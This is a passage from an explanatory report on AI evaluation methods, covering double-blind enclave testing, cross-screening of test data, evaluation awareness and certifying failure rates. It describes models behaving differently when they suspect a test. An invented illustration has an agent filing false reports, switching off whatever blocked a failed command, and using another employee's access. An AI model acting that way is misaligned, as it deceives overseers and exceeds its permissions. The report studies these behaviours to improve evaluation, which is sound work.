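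People who send data to an enclave also need to know what software it is running. So the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a signing key. When the enclave loads its software, the chip computes and signs a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the software. The signed hash is part of an attestation. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can compare the hash with the one they expect and send their data only if the two match.

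Trask and colleagues illustrate this with the old puzzle of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes both balances, reports who has more, and then deletes everything. Each millionaire checks the attestation before sending in a balance.

An AI evaluation is harder because the program itself may be secret. The developer's code may reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's code may reveal how the test works, yet each side wants to be sure that the other's code won't leak its data. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding arrays of numbers, that can't send anything out of the enclave. The evaluator gets this assurance about the hidden code without reading it.

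### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and built for speed and low cost. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it, as did the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January (Fortune, 2026).

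AVERI went first, using prompts from the MLCommons reserve. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute then ran its own unreleased prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both used PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, to manage the exchange.

Trask and colleagues, who include staff from all the organisations involved, describe the procedure in seven steps:

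1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One party starts an enclave on a rented machine. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party requests an attestation and checks that the enclave is running the agreed software.
4. If the two sides' code must fit together closely, each can supply a fake model or fake prompts for the other to practise on.
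5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves the run.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party, or parties, they have chosen.

In the pilot, the enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that AVERI and Singapore's institute could not see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI decrypted the responses to the MLCommons prompts, and its staff graded them.

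Trask and colleagues do not report safety scores or the number of prompts. Their pilot is evidence that organisations can run such a test, but without scores readers cannot judge how safe the model is. They also describe no matching test with prompts that Google could see, so readers cannot tell whether hiding the prompts changed the result.

The barrier hiding the prompts depended partly on trust in Google, which was both the developer and the cloud provider. Enclaves are usually trusted because the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break one, and here the developer was one of those two parties. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge increases the trust that evaluators must place in the company. The engineers did not have time to replace all of Google's proprietary code with open-source parts, so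 some of it was neither inspected nor included on the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

So an evaluator who feared deliberate spying by Google would still have had to trust Google to some extent. The pilot protects better against accidents. An engineer who forgets to turn off a log, or who adds old logs to a training set, cannot expose prompts that never left the enclave in readable form.

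The barrier around the certifying data was mostly missing. AVERI handled the prompts, read the responses and graded them, and nothing in the seven steps would have stopped it from looking at the responses before deciding which categories to report. There were two partial safeguards. No model had processed the reserved prompts before, so nobody could have picked them based on the answers they produced. MLCommons working groups, which included AVERI representatives, had written the criteria for a violation, but MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely with those groups.

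Larger models will be harder to test this way. The pilot used a single H100, whereas the biggest models need many chips, and the connections between those chips must also be encrypted. But Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a greater obstacle than computing power.

A 2024 trial had pointed to the same obstacle. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined ran the trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a public biology data set stood in for the institute's secret questions. With everyone on one call, writing and approving the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds went on moving the files, running the test and returning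 the result. Neither side had a secret at stake, so the trial could not show whether organisations would trust an enclave with real secrets.

### Linking a result to the model people use

Even a perfectly secret test is of little use to customers if the developer later sells them a different model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to check that customers are getting the model that was tested. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and data. The auditor and the developer then load the test and the model into an enclave, which runs the test and publishes an attestation in a public log. The attestation links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result. When a customer sends a request, it goes to an enclave that checks that its model has the same fingerprint before answering.

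Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran Llama 3.1, a model with downloadable weights, on Amazon's enclaves. These had no graphics chips, so the prototype produced only 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip. Doing without a graphics chip therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave then roughly doubled it. The Google pilot avoided the first increase because its enclave included an H100 graphics chip.

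Limited memory also forced them to compress the model. The compressed version gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases on one safety test, close to the uncompressed model's 2.6%, but it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. An attestation can prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, but anyone who relies on a test of the copy needs separate evidence that the two behave alike.

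Anyone relying on this assurance must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose whose attestation to believe. But this puts the secrets in several places, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them. Other techniques, such as zero-knowledge proofs, rely less on hardware. These proofs can show mathematically that somebody ran a computation correctly without revealing its inputs. They were among the topics at a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Schnabl and colleagues say they are still orders of magnitude slower than enclaves for checking a model's output.

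Attestation gives outsiders better reason to believe that a particular test produced a particular result, but it does not make the test a good one. If an evaluator privately tried 20 scoring rules on the same answers and then submitted one for the official run, the log would contain only one result, correctly attested. Agreeing on the test with a regulator beforehand would help only if neither the evaluator nor the regulator had seen those trials.

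### Three precedents without an enclave

Google had already been using a simpler barrier within the company. Its technical reports on the Gemini models describe "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the model development team runs to inform decisions about release. This group keeps its prompts from the developers and gives them only high-level findings, so they can work on a weakness but cannot tune the model to the exact prompts that revealed it. This should make the results more accurate. It does less to make them credible to outsiders, because both groups work for Google and the public cannot check what passed between them.

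In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings that August. Like the teams in two-team cross-screening, the companies made an exchange, but they exchanged access to models, and neither wrote a test plan for data that only the other had seen. Each chose its own tests, ran them and could read the answers before deciding what to emphasise. The exchange mainly addressed conflict of interest, since a company has a reason to want its own model to do well. It did not remove that conflict entirely, because a company may also want a rival's model to do badly.

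The third precedent is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. It doesn't test safety, but its independence came into doubt after a result was announced. In December 2024, OpenAI reported a record score on FrontierMath for its model o3. It then became widely known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set.

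Epoch AI's first public reply, posted in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong, described two safeguards, a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems and the holdout set, which OpenAI had not seen. The agreement depended entirely on OpenAI's good faith. The holdout set offered an independent check, but it was unfinished when OpenAI announced its score. Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI would have the holdout questions but not the solutions. That is a weaker barrier than hiding both, because a developer with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them.

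According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set. If the holdout set had been finished and hidden from OpenAI before the announcement, he could have given outsiders an independent reason to believe the score.

### The missing exchange of plans

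None of these evaluations had two teams write test plans for each other's unseen data. A company may have tried this design without publishing it, or a less prominent group may have tried it, but the best-known attempts to hide information in AI evaluation were all meant to solve other problems.

The August pilot had most of what the design needs. Two evaluators tested the same model, each with its own unreleased prompts. For example, AVERI could have studied the model's answers to the MLCommons prompts and written a test plan for Singapore's prompts, while Singapore's institute did the reverse. The enclave's software could have withheld the answers needed for the final tests until both plans were in a public log. It could also have run each plan without ever showing the prompts to the team that wrote it.

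However, the plans might have been poor guides because AVERI's prompts covered general hazards and the Singapore institute's covered local ones. A weakness that stood out in one set might not have appeared in the other. The teams in Wisconsin had the same problem when they split their data by religion. Randomly dividing a single pool of prompts would avoid this problem, but it would also make agreement between the two halves less informative.

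## Whether the two-team guarantee holds when the subject is an AI model

The proof behind two-team cross-screening would work for transcripts of an AI model's behaviour as well as it did for women in Wisconsin, provided that the same conditions held. The case for using the method on AI models rests on four premises:

1. The two partitions are independent.
2. What a team learns from one partition is a good guide to the other.
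3. Each team freezes its plan before anybody runs it.
4. The data are scarce, so evaluators can't just collect more.

The limit on false findings requires independence and frozen plans. It still holds if one partition is a poor guide to the other or if data are plentiful, but the method may not be worth the trouble in either case. In the first case, the plans will miss real effects, and in the second, a simpler design would do the same job.

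### What counts as one observation

Someone evaluating an AI model could split prompts, answers, conversations, users or whole tasks, and the right choice depends on what she wants to claim. Suppose she sends 500 prompts to two versions of a model and divides the results at random into partitions. If her claim covers only those 500 prompts, the only chance variation comes from the models, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. Separate calls vary independently, so the partitions are independent even if half the prompts are rewordings of the other half.

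But readers usually take a safety finding to cover requests of that kind in general. The prompts are then a sample from a much larger set, and two rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than one. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, uses 200 questions that amount to only 162 distinct ones. All the near-copies are among 66 questions about laboratory protocols, which form 28 groups, the largest with 12 members. If an evaluator assigned each question to one of two partitions by coin toss, the chance of not splitting any group would be about 1 in 275 billion.

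Splitting a group of similarly worded questions between the two partitions weakens the test. Team A might notice that a model gives dangerous help with one protocol and plan to test protocol questions in the other partition, where the same protocol appears in slightly different words. The test would then partly repeat what the team had already seen, and a weakness on one protocol could look like a weakness on protocols in general.

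The remedy is to put each group entirely in one partition, as Zhao and colleagues advised for pupils from the same school. Groups are harder to identify among prompts than among pupils. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes using software to remove prompts that share most of their words, which left about 43,000, and then taking more test prompts from entirely different sources. Software that compares wording will catch copies, but it can miss paraphrases or different requests inside the same short role-play story.

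Related prompts also make each partition smaller than it looks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey research. If n prompts come in families of m, and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree (0 for no more than chance, 1 for perfectly), the effective number of prompts is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 500 prompts in families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 500 / 3.4, or about 147. This correction helps make the error bars within a partition accurate, but it doesn't fix a split that put prompts from the same family in different partitions.

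Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur describes a safety test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts. Splitting those 1,640 answers at random would put about 15 of every 16 prompts in both partitions. Translations can also cause the problem, because some multilingual tests ask the same questions in every language. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats all versions of a question as one cluster, so an evaluator who wants English in one partition and Swahili in the other needs different questions in each. For logs of real use, the natural unit to split by is often the user or the company, since one programmer may bring the same code to a model hundreds of times.

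Both partitions usually come from the same model, but this does not break independence. The model is the subject of the claim and stays the same throughout, so its quirks are part of what the evaluator is measuring. The guarantee therefore covers only that model, not the next version.

### Random halves or a meaningful split

Splitting by language, hazard or deployment setting, like splitting by religion, carries the risk that what Team A learns may not apply to the other partition. A model may refuse a plainly worded request but answer it when somebody puts it in the past tense, in another language, in code or inside a role-play. Several attacks that Kaur cites have worked this way. If Team A had only the plain requests, it would see refusals everywhere and have nothing to test, and the study would miss a real weakness.

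A split between test prompts and real use may have this problem too. Kaur measured how similar prompts were in wording and meaning, using two popular sets of harmful requests and 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not measure how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

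AI evaluators have an advantage over the researchers in Wisconsin, who had to work with the women's existing histories, because evaluators can write their own prompts. If they write prompts for every hazard in both languages, with different requests in each, a split by language still lets each team learn about every hazard. If the model seems likely to behave differently in the two languages, evaluators can instead use the random 20/20/60 split that Roy and colleagues suggested.

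### Freezing a test that adapts

In Wisconsin, the women had answered the surveys before anybody wrote a plan. In a multi-turn attack, the data are created only when the attack runs. Each message depends on the model's last reply, so a team cannot write the messages beforehand, but it can specify the procedure for producing them.

The partitions can then be two lists of goals, such as pieces of harmful advice that an attacker should try to obtain. Team A can try any attack on its own list. It might find that the model complies when the attacker breaks a request into innocent-looking steps. It then writes this tactic into the attacker's instructions, freezes them and runs the attacker on the other list. The attacker can still improvise, as long as the plan fixes which model or people do the attacking, what instructions and tools they have, how many turns they get and when they must stop. The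 plan also has to fix the grader and the score that counts as a success.

The plan must fix the number of attempts too, since success rates depend on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which automated attackers adapted to the model's answers. With a budget of n attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them.

Evaluators also have to count trials correctly. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run only one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared memory. So 40 goals with one campaign each provide at most 40 trials, however long the transcripts are, and fewer if the attacker carries lessons from one goal to the next. Real attackers do learn as they go, though. A team can allow this by treating a whole run of goals as one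 campaign, but it will then need many such runs to test anything.

The model being attacked must also stay the same. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of how much AI helps people with a task. One had noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in its guide that two hosting companies may serve the same model with different capabilities, and advises evaluators to record the version, host, settings and code for every run. If the developer will not keep the version fixed, the evaluator can at least run the comparisons side by side, in random order, so that an update affects both arms alike.

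### When evaluators can collect more data

Roy and colleagues designed their method for a single data set with unusual strengths. Researchers cannot go back to 1957 to recruit more graduates for it, whereas many AI evaluators can get a thousand new prompts within hours.

When new prompts are that easy to produce, one team is enough. It explores the first batch freely, publishes its plan, and only then has somebody write the second batch. The plan can use the whole 5% error allowance instead of half, and a third batch can supply a replication. Outsiders also don't have to trust that two groups of colleagues never talked, because nobody could have seen answers to prompts that did not exist when the plan was published. The new prompts must be new in substance, though, and a language model filling in the same twenty templates will produce more near-copies.

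Some data remain scarce, such as FrontierMath problems, which take an expert days to write. The Network's guide suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the test items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result. With 300 problems, that leaves 60 to 90 for the final test. In cross-screening, all 300 would appear in a final test, 150 under each plan.

Developers have plenty of logs of real use, but nearly everyone else has few. To study whether models can recognise tests, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gathered 333 transcripts of real use from public sources for *EvalDetectBench*, and they warn that these are unlikely to match any one company's traffic. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used records of the UK AI Security Institute's own staff working with the coding tool Claude Code. Records of real attacks are even scarcer, and Kaur knows of no large public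 collection. Once a developer withdraws a model, logs of its use also become irreplaceable.

Human uplift trials most resemble the situation in Wisconsin. They randomly give some people access to an AI model and measure how much better those people do at a task, such as planning laboratory work, than people without it. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. Experts are expensive to recruit (one trial used law students because lawyers cost too much), and repeating a trial on a newer model means finding new people. Roy and colleagues suggest extending their design to randomised trials, and note that US drug regulators often require two trials before accepting that a drug works.

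Yet these trials can also be too small to divide. Suppose a trial has 110 participants, half of them with AI, and one planned test at the 5% level for whether AI helps. It has an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of about half a standard deviation. With two teams, each plan runs on 55 people at the 2.5% level, and the benefit must be about three-quarters of a standard deviation to have the same chance of being detected. Exploration would have to improve the choice of outcome a great deal to make up for this loss of sensitivity.

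An evaluator with scarce data and only one team can combine a preset rule with free exploration. The *Protocol for an Observational Study on the Effects of Paternal Alcohol Use* (2024), which concerns fathers' drinking and their children's later lives, does this with two groups. The rule turns the first group's data into a plan for the second. The researchers explore only the second group's data and use what they find to plan the tests for the first. They don't need a second team because they never explore both groups.

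### A bias that both partitions can share

If two teams test a model properly and replicate a finding, chance is an unlikely explanation. But both partitions usually involve the same grader and the same software around the model, and an error in either could produce the same false pattern twice. Repeating a New York fish study in Philadelphia has the same problem. Badly chosen grading instructions, like some that Zhang may have tried, would distort both partitions.

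The model can also be a source of shared bias if it recognises tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently in them. Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Because they asked the question outright, the researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted.

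Models often give no sign of noticing that they are being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of all six models they studied differed to some degree between test prompts and real ones. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers on an honesty test contained no hint that it suspected a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers contained one. Discarding transcripts in which a model mentions being tested will therefore not remove the bias.

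Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares tests directly with real use, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. The text suggested test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, and in less than 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to share them. The tool sometimes invents details, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

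Awareness matters for safety findings only if it changes behaviour, and there is experimental evidence that it does. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour and adding such reasoning led to less. They define the evaluation differential as

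ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions and P_D is its rate in conditions like real use. More test runs give a more precise estimate of P_T and no information about P_D. Splitting the runs between two teams does not help with this.

A replicated improvement could even be due entirely to greater awareness of being tested. Suppose an old and a new version of a model both misbehave in 10% of the tasks they take to be real, and never in tasks they take to be tests. If the old version recognises 20% of tests and the new one 60%, the old version will misbehave in 8% of test tasks and the new one in 4%. Both partitions would show misbehaviour falling by half, and two isolated teams could replicate this without error. If neither version ever mistook real work for a test, both would still misbehave in 10% of real tasks, and customers would see no change. The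 statistical guarantee would still hold, because the versions do behave differently in tests, but it would be a mistake to take the finding to be about real use.

The concern has already affected judgements of leading models. Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and, according to the AI publication Transformer, concluded that because of the model's higher awareness "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of another frontier model for much the same reason. A model may also behave worse in a test if it decides that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The concern is most serious for claims that a model does not misbehave.

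### Which split would make the biases differ?

Splitting the Wisconsin data by religion was meant to keep one hidden bias from explaining both results. The table applies the same idea to the ways an AI evaluator might divide her data.

| Split | What may differ | What both partitions probably still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves | Chance alone | Every bias |
| Language | The model's safety training, the grader's accuracy | Test format and its telltale signs |
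| Hazard | How strictly the model refuses | Test format, grader |
| Attackers used in training and new attackers | How familiar the model is with the attack | Grader, surrounding software |
| Constructed tests and real use | Whether the model has reason to suspect a test | Grader, unless the evaluator uses more than one |

OpenAI could already split its GPT-6 Astra test results by attacker, because half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that had not generated any of Astra's training data. A weakness that appeared against both kinds of attacker could not be due to one attacker's style.

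Awareness also varies with the kind of test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often the model Beam said it was being tested. On most of the developer's safety tests, the rate was about the same as on real prompts, but it was higher on jailbreak tests, partly because Beam sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. The bias might therefore differ somewhat between jailbreaks and ordinary harmful requests. But the developer counted only what Beam said, which is a poor measure of what it had noticed.

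Constructed tests and real use make the best pair for this purpose. Suppose a new version of an agent exceeds its permissions more often than the old one in both. To explain away both results, a sceptic would need two separate biases that happened to point the same way. If the new version recognised the tests and treated them as a game, that would not explain the real cases. If customers gave the new version harder jobs, that would not explain the test results, because both versions had the same tasks in the tests.

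Real use, however, may contain hardly any of the situations that matter most. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* distinguishes between awareness of being tested that comes from the task and awareness that comes from the environment. Evaluators can make an environment more realistic, but a model may still suspect a test when the task is one that nobody would yet give to an AI. Such tasks have no logs to compare, and a team that had seen only routine work would have little idea what to test.

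Replaying real tasks with a new model is a compromise. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But replays also contain signs that they are tests. Li and colleagues found that models judged real transcripts written by Claude to be less test-like than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the difference remained after a different model rewrote the last nine messages. A replay that begins with another model's side of the conversation may still look odd to the model continuing it.

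Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that anyone measuring the gap between tests and real use must grade both in the same way, or the gap may come from the grading. But if one grader scores both partitions, its errors can recur in both and make a false finding look replicated. The evaluator can address both problems by having two different graders score everything and counting a finding as replicated only if it holds under both.

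### An illustration with agent logs

This example and its numbers are invented. A company sells an AI agent that does coding and customer service work. For one month, it randomly assigned each client to the old version or the new one. Then it withdrew the old version, so nobody can collect more of this data. The company wants to know whether the new version behaves worse.

The researchers first meet without looking at how the agents behaved. They draw one task from each of 4,000 unrelated clients. They put 2,000 coding tasks in one partition and 2,000 customer service tasks in the other, with 1,000 tasks per version in each. They choose this split because the two kinds of task differ so much in the work, the tools and the people giving instructions. They also agree to study two outcomes, false reports (the agent says it has done something that it has not) and unauthorised actions, with a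 total error rate of 5%.

Team A then explores the coding tasks and sees that the new version makes more false reports and takes more unauthorised actions. In the transcripts, many of these actions came just after a command had failed, when the agent switched off whatever was blocking it. Team A's plan for customer service has two tests, each at the 0.0125 level. One tests whether the new version makes more false reports, and the other tests whether it takes more unauthorised actions.

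Team B explores the customer service data. It finds a clear rise in false reports but only a slight rise in unauthorised actions, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.19). A preset rule with a cut-off of 0.025 would have dropped unauthorised actions from the plan. But Team B reads the cases and finds several in which the new version, unable to issue a refund, used another employee's access. It suspects that this would happen more often in coding, where agents meet more obstacles, so its plan for the coding data tests both outcomes, also at 0.0125 each.

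Both teams freeze their plans, and the researchers run each plan on the partition its authors have not seen.

| Outcome and partition | Plan written by | Old version | New version | p-value | Difference, with 97.5% interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports, coding | Team B | 3.0% | 6.0% | 0.0006 | 3.0 (0.9 to 5.1) |
| False reports, customer service | Team A | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0.0016 | 2.5 (0.6 to 4.4) |
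| Unauthorised actions, coding | Team B | 2.0% | 4.5% | 0.0008 | 2.5 (0.7 to 4.3) |
| Unauthorised actions, customer service | Team A | 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.19 | 0.6 (−0.9 to 2.1) |

When reporting the results, the researchers can call the rise in false reports a replicable finding, because both plans tested it and both rejected the null hypothesis. They cannot call the rise in unauthorised actions replicable, but the coding result lets them reject its global null. They should not tell customer service clients that nothing has changed, since the interval includes rises of up to 2.1 points. The intervals are at 97.5% because Roy and colleagues prove that this level keeps the expected share of intervals that miss the true value to 5% or less when each team chooses which effects to estimate in the other's data.

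Random assignment rules out the possibility that the new version had more difficult clients. Evaluation awareness is an unlikely explanation because the tasks were real. Grader error is a more serious worry. Suppose one language model graded all 4,000 transcripts, and the new version writes longer summaries. If the grader tends to misclassify "the next step is to update the record" as a claim to have updated it, false reports will seem to rise in both coding and customer service. To check, the company could ask people to compare a random sample of the summaries with logs of the agent's actions, without telling them which version wrote each summary.

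## Finding a failure and certifying its absence

The company in that example wanted to know whether a new agent behaved worse than an old one. Someone deciding whether to release a model may instead need to know whether it can fail in a particular way, such as by explaining how to make a nerve agent, or how often it fails. Or they may want assurance that it fails less often than some limit, which is what a certifier provides.

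### A failure that anyone can reproduce

Suppose a red team finds a prompt that makes a model write working code for a cyberattack. Anyone with access to the model can send the prompt again and read the answer, so an information barrier adds very little to the finding's credibility. This is true whether the team tried ten prompts or ten million, and even if its members had seen every earlier result.

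Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof". Kaur calculates that if a procedure has a 1% chance of reporting such a weakness by mistake, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the weakness is real by about 100.

Somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judgment can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a published comparison of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but complying would clearly have broken those rules in only one case. The remedy is for someone else to read the prompts and answers, regardless of what the red team knew when it wrote the prompts.

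### A rate needs a population

Evaluators often report a failure rate without saying what it is a fraction of. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack success rate estimates a definite quantity only if the evaluator has specified what counts as success, which goals attackers have, how common each goal is, and what tools and how many attempts attackers get.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method took the most promising of 392 answers to each prompt, whereas the old one got a single answer. A model with a 1% chance of complying on each try has about a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 prompts to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the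 prompts, their grader marked at least one answer as a success. The best jailbreak in the published comparison had scored 88% on that model, with a somewhat different grader.

A red team's own cases can't give a population failure rate, because the team looks where it expects failures, drops tactics that don't work and builds on those that do. If 30 of its 200 prompts succeed, the 15% success rate reflects the team's skill and persistence as well as the model's weakness. Ordinary users might trigger the same failure once in a million requests.

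To estimate how often customers will see a failure, the evaluator has to define a population, such as all requests from customers last month, and pick cases from it at random. Hiding the certifying data does not remove this requirement. If a team froze its favourite attack and ran it on a random sample of unseen goals, the result would be a fair estimate only of how often that attack works on goals of that kind.

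Kaur shows that a clean result on one population puts no upper limit on the failure rate in another. Suppose a model fails on every request in Welsh, and one test request in 10,000 is in Welsh. A test of 3,000 requests will probably find no failures, but the model will fail every time a customer writes in Welsh.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

The two-team guarantee that Roy and colleagues rely on limits the chance of announcing an effect that does not exist. It does not protect against declaring a model safe when it isn't, which is usually the error a certifier fears more. If the null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong, a test that finds nothing does not show that the hypothesis is true, and small or poorly designed tests are more likely to find nothing.

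Drug regulators know this problem from trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to detect a real difference. A trial without it is more likely to conclude falsely that the new drug is no worse, but no more likely to conclude falsely that the drug is better. The US Food and Drug Administration adds that finding a difference proves the trial was able to detect one, whereas a trial that finds none generally contains no such proof.

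The certifier can shift the burden of proof by reversing the null hypothesis. Let p be the model's true failure rate and p0 the highest rate she will accept. Her null hypothesis is that p is at least p0, so she treats the model as unsafe until the data show otherwise.

Suppose she draws n independent random cases and none of them fails. If the true rate were exactly p0, the chance of this would be (1 − p0)^n, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. She certifies the model only if that chance is no more than α:

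(1 − p0)^n ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p0).

To certify that the failure rate is below one in a thousand (p0 = 0.001), the tester needs 2,995 clean cases at α = 0.05 and 3,688 at α = 0.025. At α = 0.05, the required number is approximately 3 divided by p0.

A small test works against a developer trying to certify that failures are rare. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. By Kaur's calculation, a model with a failure rate of one in a thousand would still have a 59% chance of passing every prompt, so no result on AdvBench can certify that a model's rate is below that level. Passing every prompt does support the weaker claim that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

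The cases must be independent, and they are easy to overcount. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes a certificate for language models that read long records of events. Each test input contains about 43,700 events, but errors within an input may be related, so the whole input counts as one case and passes only if the model reads every event correctly. Passing all 299 inputs, or about 13 million events, therefore certifies only that a new input has at least a 99% chance of passing. A single failure would lower the certified chance to 98.4%. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 inputs to certify 99%.

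The evaluator has to choose between 299 and 473 trials before the run. If she plans for 299, sees a failure and then runs another 299, a system that fails 1% of the time gets two chances to pass, and its chance of a false certificate rises from 5% to nearly 10%. A frozen plan prevents this, as long as the certifier hears about every run.

The rule can also reject good models. A model whose true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 cases without a failure. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives a general formula for the chance that a system with a given error rate will obtain its certificate, so a developer can calculate this before paying for the test. A larger test that allows a few failures gives such a model a better chance of passing without making a false certificate more likely.

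### One certificate or a choice of several

Suppose a certifier splits the cases into English and Swahili and decides beforehand to issue a single certificate, saying that the model fails less than once in a thousand times in each language. She will issue it only if the model passes the tests in both languages. How strict must each test be?

She can test each language at the full 5% level. The certificate is false if the rate is too high in at least one language. She would issue it by mistake only if the model passed in that language, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Requiring the model to pass a second test cannot raise that chance. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) applies it to generic drugs, which must deliver neither too much nor too little of the active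 ingredient.

If she is instead willing to certify whichever language passes, she has two chances to make a mistake and has to divide the 5% between them. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) draws the same distinction. If a migraine drug has to relieve both the pain and the patient's most troublesome other symptom, each test can use the full error rate. But the company must correct for having two chances if a burn treatment could win approval either by closing wounds faster or by reducing scars.

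| Rule for issuing certificates, with a limit of 0.1% | Error rate for each test | Clean cases needed in each test |
|---|---|---|
| One preset certificate, both partitions must pass | 0.05 | 2,995 |
| Either partition may earn its own certificate | 0.025 | 3,688 |
| Any of 20 hazard categories may earn its own certificate | 0.0025 | 5,989 |

Without the correction in the last row, a developer could test 20 categories on 2,995 cases each and advertise any that showed no failures. The risk of at least one false certificate could then reach 64%, the same as for the evaluator who made 20 comparisons.

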